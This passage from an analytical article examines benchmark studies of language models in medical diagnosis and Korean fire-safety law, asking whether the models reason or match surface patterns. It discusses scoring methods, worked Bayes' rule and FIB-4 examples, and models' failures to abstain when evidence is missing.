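|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 | 57 of 68 | 9 |
| o3-mini | 65 of 68 | 54 of 68 | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 of 68 | 42 of 68 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 of 68 | 40 of 68 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 58 of 68 | 33 of 68 | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 of 68 | 29 of 68 | 38 |

The three middle rows follow the article's table, but its text matches the same drops to the models differently, with 26 points for GPT-4o, 34 for Claude and 37 for Gemini. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the figures are out of date.

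Bedi and colleagues interpret the drops in scores as a sign of pattern matching rather than reasoning. Their experiment is better than the legal version, which used unscreened questions, because a clinician checked the 100 medical questions and 32 failed. The models may instead have avoided the answer "none", as other models did on general exam questions. Molfetta and colleagues made the same substitution in both fields and found that scores fell less in medicine than in law.

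The researchers also warn that models this fragile would be unreliable with patients whose illness looks unfamiliar. That does not follow from this test, which changed the answer choices but not the patient's details. To test the warning directly, they would have to change a symptom or test result in a way that changes the correct diagnosis.

### When matching is a sound method

Pattern matching is often the right way to reason in diagnosis, although in this argument the two are opposites. A statute lists conditions that together settle a case, but few diseases have such a list. Fever and a cough occur in influenza, pneumonia and many other illnesses, and some people with pneumonia have no fever. A doctor therefore has to judge which illness is most likely from how common each one is and how often it causes these symptoms.

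Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, describes how to combine the two. For a single finding,

- probability of the disease = *s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + *w* × (1 − *p*))

where *p* is the share of similar patients who have the disease, *s* is the share of those with the disease who show the finding, and *w* is the share of the others who show it.

Suppose 80% of people with a certain disease have a shadow on their chest X-ray, and 10% of other patients do too. At a clinic where 1% of patients have the disease, a shadow raises the probability of disease to about 7%. On a hospital ward where 20% have it, the same shadow raises it to 67%. No rule of the form "a shadow means this disease" is right in both places. A model that has learned from many cases how findings and diseases go together is using the information that should decide the diagnosis. It will go wrong if those cases differ from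 the patients in front of it, for instance because medical journals prefer to publish cases of rare diseases.

A dosage limit is different. Suppose a drug's instructions halve the maximum dose for patients whose kidney function is below a stated level. The usual dose is correct for most patients, because their kidneys are healthy, but it is dangerous for those the limit protects. Once a doctor knows that a patient's kidney function is below that level, the number of earlier patients who took the usual dose safely no longer matters. Fire codes work the same way, as do the written eligibility criteria for clinical trials, one of the tasks in the structured decomposition experiment.

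Medical cases often contain both kinds of step. A doctor may recognize a probable illness from its pattern and then have to apply a fixed rule about how to treat it.

### Possible diagnoses and the final diagnosis

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 published cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, and scored the steps of each case separately. The models first answered questions about the differential diagnosis, the list of illnesses that could explain what the doctor knows so far. They then answered questions about which tests to order, the final diagnosis and treatment. They received new information at each stage and could still see the earlier stages.

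Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that all the models named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time. Rao and colleagues conclude that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers", whereas doctors keep several possibilities open.

The failure rate depends heavily on how answers are marked. An answer got full credit only if it included every correct option and no incorrect ones. Suppose the answer key for a breathless patient lists pneumonia, asthma, heart failure and a blood clot in the lung. A model that names only pneumonia has collapsed onto a single answer, but a model that names the first three conditions also fails.

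The study's other scores show that many of the failed lists were partly right. Its main measure plots a model's accuracy on the five kinds of question as a five-sided shape (the fifth kind is a miscellaneous group) and compares the area with that of a perfect model. If the accuracies, in order around the shape, are *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and *e*, then

- score = (*ab* + *bc* + *cd* + *de* + *ea*) / 5

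If *a*, the accuracy on differentials, were 0.2 and the other four accuracies were perfect, the score would be 0.68. Grok 4 scored 0.78, which requires an accuracy of at least 0.45 on differentials, but it produced a fully correct list less than a fifth of the time. The accuracy figures must therefore give credit for partly correct lists.

A statistical model in the paper estimates that accuracy is about 21 percentage points lower on differentials than on final diagnoses. Accuracy on final diagnoses was above 90%, which implies roughly 70% to 79% on differentials. If this is the share of options judged correctly, and errors are independent, a language model at 75% would get every option right on a six-option question about 18% of the time. It would therefore fail about 82% of the time, which is close to the reported failure rate. The same arithmetic explained some of the low scores on legal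 precedents.

Nearly every model still did worse on the differentials than on the final diagnoses. One possible reason is that test results have ruled out most of the alternatives by the final stage. Deciding which illnesses belong on an early list also takes judgment, so a good doctor's list might differ from the Manual's. Rao and colleagues did not give the task to doctors. They also left optional reasoning settings off, which probably lowered the scores. The cases are public, so some models may have remembered the final diagnoses. Counting the illnesses that models left out separately from those they wrongly added would show whether models settle on one answer too early.

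### Recalling a guideline and using it

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares what models know with what they do for a particular patient. Physicians wrote 1,536 test items in Chinese and linked each medical claim in the marking criteria to a passage in a guideline or similar source. The ten models scored between 0.975 and 0.997 on multiple-choice questions about named guidelines. They earned between 0.292 and 0.658 of the available points when a short scenario stated the clinical question and supplied the necessary facts, and between 0.182 and 0.447 when they received a real laboratory report and had to notice the problem themselves.

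This resembles the Chinese civil cases, in which models could identify when an old statute applied but did not apply it unless prompted. The levels are harder to compare here because the guideline questions were multiple choice and the others required written answers. Giving a model the same laboratory report with and without the clinical question would isolate the effect of having to notice the problem.

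The benchmark also groups its criteria by ability. The models averaged 0.976 for clinical safety, 0.543 for clinical reasoning and 0.236 for evidence-based decision-making. The safety score measures the absence of listed errors, such as altering a test result or misusing a threshold, so an empty answer would score 1. Zhao and colleagues say that the high scores do not mean the answers would be safe to use.

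Missing citations partly explain the lowest average. On the laboratory reports, many of the criteria for evidence-based decisions required the model to state the relevant rule and name its source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompt called only for an interpretation of the case. A model could therefore reach the right conclusion and still lose these points, much as it could answer Taiwan's bar exam questions correctly without citing an article. Every model scored higher for applying the evidence (0.366 on average) than for stating it (0.165).

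Missing citations cannot explain the average of 0.392 for calculations. One scenario concerns the risk of liver scarring in a patient with fatty liver disease, which doctors estimate with the FIB-4 index:

- FIB-4 = age × AST / (platelet count × √ALT)

AST and ALT are liver enzymes, and platelets are cells that help blood to clot. A 70-year-old with an AST of 45, an ALT of 36 and a platelet count of 150 has no single result that looks alarming. But the FIB-4 index, which combines these results with age, is 3.5, and doctors commonly treat a value above about 2.7 as a sign of advanced liver scarring. A reader who judges the report by its appearance will miss the risk. Models may get low marks for calculation because they did not calculate the index, miscalculated it, or did not explain what it meant, and the average does not distinguish between these failures.

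The average for recommending what to do next was lower still, at 0.160. Some of those recommendations follow Chinese guidelines, so answers based on equivalent international guidance may not have received credit. Longer answers also scored higher, by about 0.058 per 1,000 characters. No physicians took the test, so it is unclear how far the models fall below a doctor's score.

### Critical and trivial criteria

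*A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) reports a more alarming result. Clinicians wrote five difficult cases and 184 marking criteria, each weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). The table shows how often three models met the criteria.

| Weight | Number of criteria | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT 5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
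| 1 (trivial) | 10 | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 44 | 27% | 34% | 45% |
| 4 | 21 | 24% | 38% | 38% |
| 5 (critical) | 108 | 32% | 32% | 42% |

Ismail and colleagues call this an inversion of clinical priority, but the contrast depends on the ten trivial criteria. Performance does not fall consistently as the weight rises from 3 to 5, and Gemini did better on the critical criteria than on those weighted 3 or 4. The models also met nearly all the criteria for style and for following instructions, which probably make up most of the trivial ones. The table therefore fits a simpler explanation, that models are more reliable at formatting a document well than at getting its medical content right.

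Case selection also contributed to the result. The researchers kept a case only if the three models averaged less than 0.60 on it, and that average weights a critical criterion five times as heavily as a trivial one. Cases on which models met the critical criteria would have had little chance of being included.

One obstetric case also has an outsized effect on the results. It contains 33 of the 55 critical criteria, out of 108, that no model met. Without this case, the share of critical criteria that no model met falls from 51% to 31%, and the share that Claude Opus 4.7 met rises from 42% to at least 57%.

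The obstetric patient had asthma and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Labetalol is a standard drug for pre-eclampsia but can narrow the airways of people with asthma. All three models ruled it out because of the asthma. The clinicians wanted them to assess how severe the asthma was and weigh that risk against the danger of uncontrolled blood pressure. The models may have matched a familiar pairing of labetalol and asthma, or applied a real warning as if it had no exceptions.

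Another case is closer to surface matching. A patient was admitted to hospital with heart failure. The patient's level of BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain, then fell from 1,240 to 680. The fall was evidence that excess fluid was no longer the main problem, but all three models kept to the admission diagnosis. That diagnosis conflicted with the later evidence, much as the cue conflicts with the rule in some of the hearsay questions. Because there was only one such patient, the case shows that models from 2026 make this error, but not how often.

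### Does sound reasoning rule out matching?

Models did better in a study of real patients at a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, gave ten models the notes, laboratory results and scans of 300 patients. Pairs of specialists provided and explained the reference diagnoses. A jury of three language models then scored each answer from 1 to 5. For diagnosis, GPT-5.1 averaged 3.36 and the weakest model averaged 2.91, while the hospital doctors' recorded diagnoses averaged 2.72.

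The jury also scored the models' explanations. Across all models and patients, the scores for diagnosis and for clinical reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.85 and never differed by three points or more. Bassett and colleagues write that this "rules out superficial pattern-matching diagnosis".

The correlation between correct diagnoses and justifications like the specialists' does not show that the model reasons from rules, because matching would produce it too. A model could pick each diagnosis by its resemblance to familiar cases and then write the textbook justification for it. Its justification would resemble the specialists' when the diagnosis was right and would support the wrong disease when it was not, so a wrong diagnosis would lower both scores. In one of the study's examples, a patient has acute hepatitis B. The specialists cited a positive test for the virus's surface antigen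 and a positive test for IgM antibodies, which suggests a recent infection. The model cited the same two tests, as would anyone who had only learned that these results go with that diagnosis.

The scoring could raise the correlation further. The same jury gave both scores, so an answer that impressed it might do well on both. The paper defines good reasoning as reasoning that matches the specialists', but also says the jury did not see the specialists' reasoning. If so, the jury could judge an explanation only by how well it fitted the reference diagnosis, which would make a high correlation almost inevitable.

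An edit that changes the correct answer would be a better test. If the IgM result were changed to negative while the surface antigen stayed positive, the infection would more likely be chronic than acute, and a model that used the result should change its diagnosis.

The study came close to such an experiment by accident. The researchers first supplied the radiologists' written reports as images too small to read. When they reran the cases with legible reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro's combined score rose from 2.90 to 3.28, and five of the other six models in the comparison improved by 0.09 to 0.21. Most of the models were evidently using the information in the reports. But a radiologist's report often states a conclusion, so a model can use it without much reasoning about the scan.

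The study also found that its scores may understate the models' accuracy. Senior specialists reviewed the 20 cases on which the models and the original specialists disagreed most. Measured against the seniors' diagnoses, nine of the ten models scored higher than the original specialists. The seniors had seen both sets of diagnoses, and cases chosen for disagreement are weak evidence about ordinary ones. Still, some of the models' supposed errors were probably errors in the reference answers.

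In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* reported a larger advantage over doctors. Its system, MAI-DxO, was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for general physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Both the system and the doctors had to ask questions and order tests to get the facts, so neither could answer just by recognizing a complete case description.

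That format also tests the ability Rao and colleagues found weakest, because choosing a useful test requires some idea of which illnesses are still possible. MAI-DxO has several AI agents that propose and debate diagnoses, a structure the models in the MSD Manual cases lacked. 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that much of the system's accuracy came from improvements in the underlying models, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best.

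The hard cases had appeared in a journal, so the models may have been trained on some of them. Prior exposure is a less likely explanation for the results on the emergency cases, which came from hospital records. The comparison with doctors is also limited because it included no specialists, who usually handle cases as hard as the journal's. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients, which a planned hospital study may help to show.

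None of this shows whether MAI-DxO relies on surface matching or reasons from first principles. The question matters less in diagnosis than in law. Comparing a patient with thousands of earlier ones is a good method if it identifies the illness more often than a doctor can and if new patients resemble the earlier ones closely enough.

### A fire rule with a missing part

A building inspector must decide whether a floor needs sprinklers by what the regulations require, even if most similar floors have none. In South Korea the answer may be spread over several texts, because an act sets out general duties and leaves the details to decrees, rules and technical standards. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, built a benchmark called SearchFireSafety from 131 of these laws and regulations.

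One question in the benchmark concerns a "windowless floor", a legal category that can bring extra requirements such as sprinklers. A floor can have windows and still count as windowless, as long as its qualifying openings add up to no more than one thirtieth of its floor area. The fire decree that contains this rule refers to a decree under the Building Act for how to measure floor area. That decree measures to the centerlines of the enclosing walls or columns.

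Suppose the floor measures 1,015 square meters by that method and has 32 square meters of qualifying openings. One thirtieth of the area is about 33.8 square meters, so the floor counts as windowless. Someone who measured only inside the inner walls and got 900 square meters would set the threshold at 30 square meters and conclude that the floor is not windowless. The everyday meaning of "floor area" is a surface cue here, and a reader needs the second decree to see that it is misleading.

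Search programs can make a related mistake because they usually look for passages that resemble the question, and a question about windows may not resemble the definition of floor area needed to answer it. On 876 real questions sent to the National Fire Agency, one search program found 48.7% of the necessary provisions in its first ten results. When Chae and colleagues also made it follow the citations from one provision to another, the figure rose to 53.3%. With a second program, it rose only from 53.8% to 54.7%. Both programs still left nearly half of the necessary provisions out of the top ten.

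The researchers then tested what models do when a provision is missing. They used GPT-4o to write 3,395 multiple-choice questions, each of which requires two linked provisions, and removed those that could be answered from the first provision alone. They gave models no provisions, both provisions, or only the first. In the last case, the correct choice was that the given information did not settle the question. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

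| Model | No provisions | Both provisions | First provision only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.6 | 85.2 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.5 | 86.1 | 54.4 |
| Exaone3.5-7.8B | 58.4 | 81.7 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.3 | 79.5 | 51.3 |
| HyperClovaX-14B | 65.1 | 84.5 | 43.0 |

The models differed little when they had both provisions. When one was missing, HyperClovaX-14B still answered more than half the time, although the instructions told it to abstain if the evidence was insufficient. All five models are old, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

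A model that always abstained would get every question in the last column right, so the last two columns need to be read together. They imply that GPT-4o handled both versions of a question correctly in 57% to 72% of cases, and HyperClovaX-14B in 27% to 43%. GPT-5, a stronger model, showed a similar weakness on the Korean legal questions with missing statutes.

Chae and colleagues describe the failures to abstain as hallucination, meaning confident invention. Some of these answers may have been correctly recalled from memory, since the models got 56% to 67% of the questions right without any provisions. The paper does not report how often the unsupported answers were correct. Relying on memory is risky in this field even when the answer is correct, because the rules change. South Korea reorganized its fire standards in 2022, and the researchers say that models trained on older text often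 state obsolete requirements.

Further training on legal text made the problem worse. Both Qwen models became more accurate when given either no provisions or both provisions, but they abstained less often when the second provision was missing. Being more familiar with the subject seems to have made them more likely to answer, whether or not they had the rule needed to decide the question.

A conventional program could catch many of these errors before a model answers. The fire decree cites the definition of floor area by article number, so a program can check whether that article was supplied and, if not, fetch it or stop. Doctors have no comparable check for a differential diagnosis, because a list of symptoms doesn't include references to the illnesses they may have forgotten.
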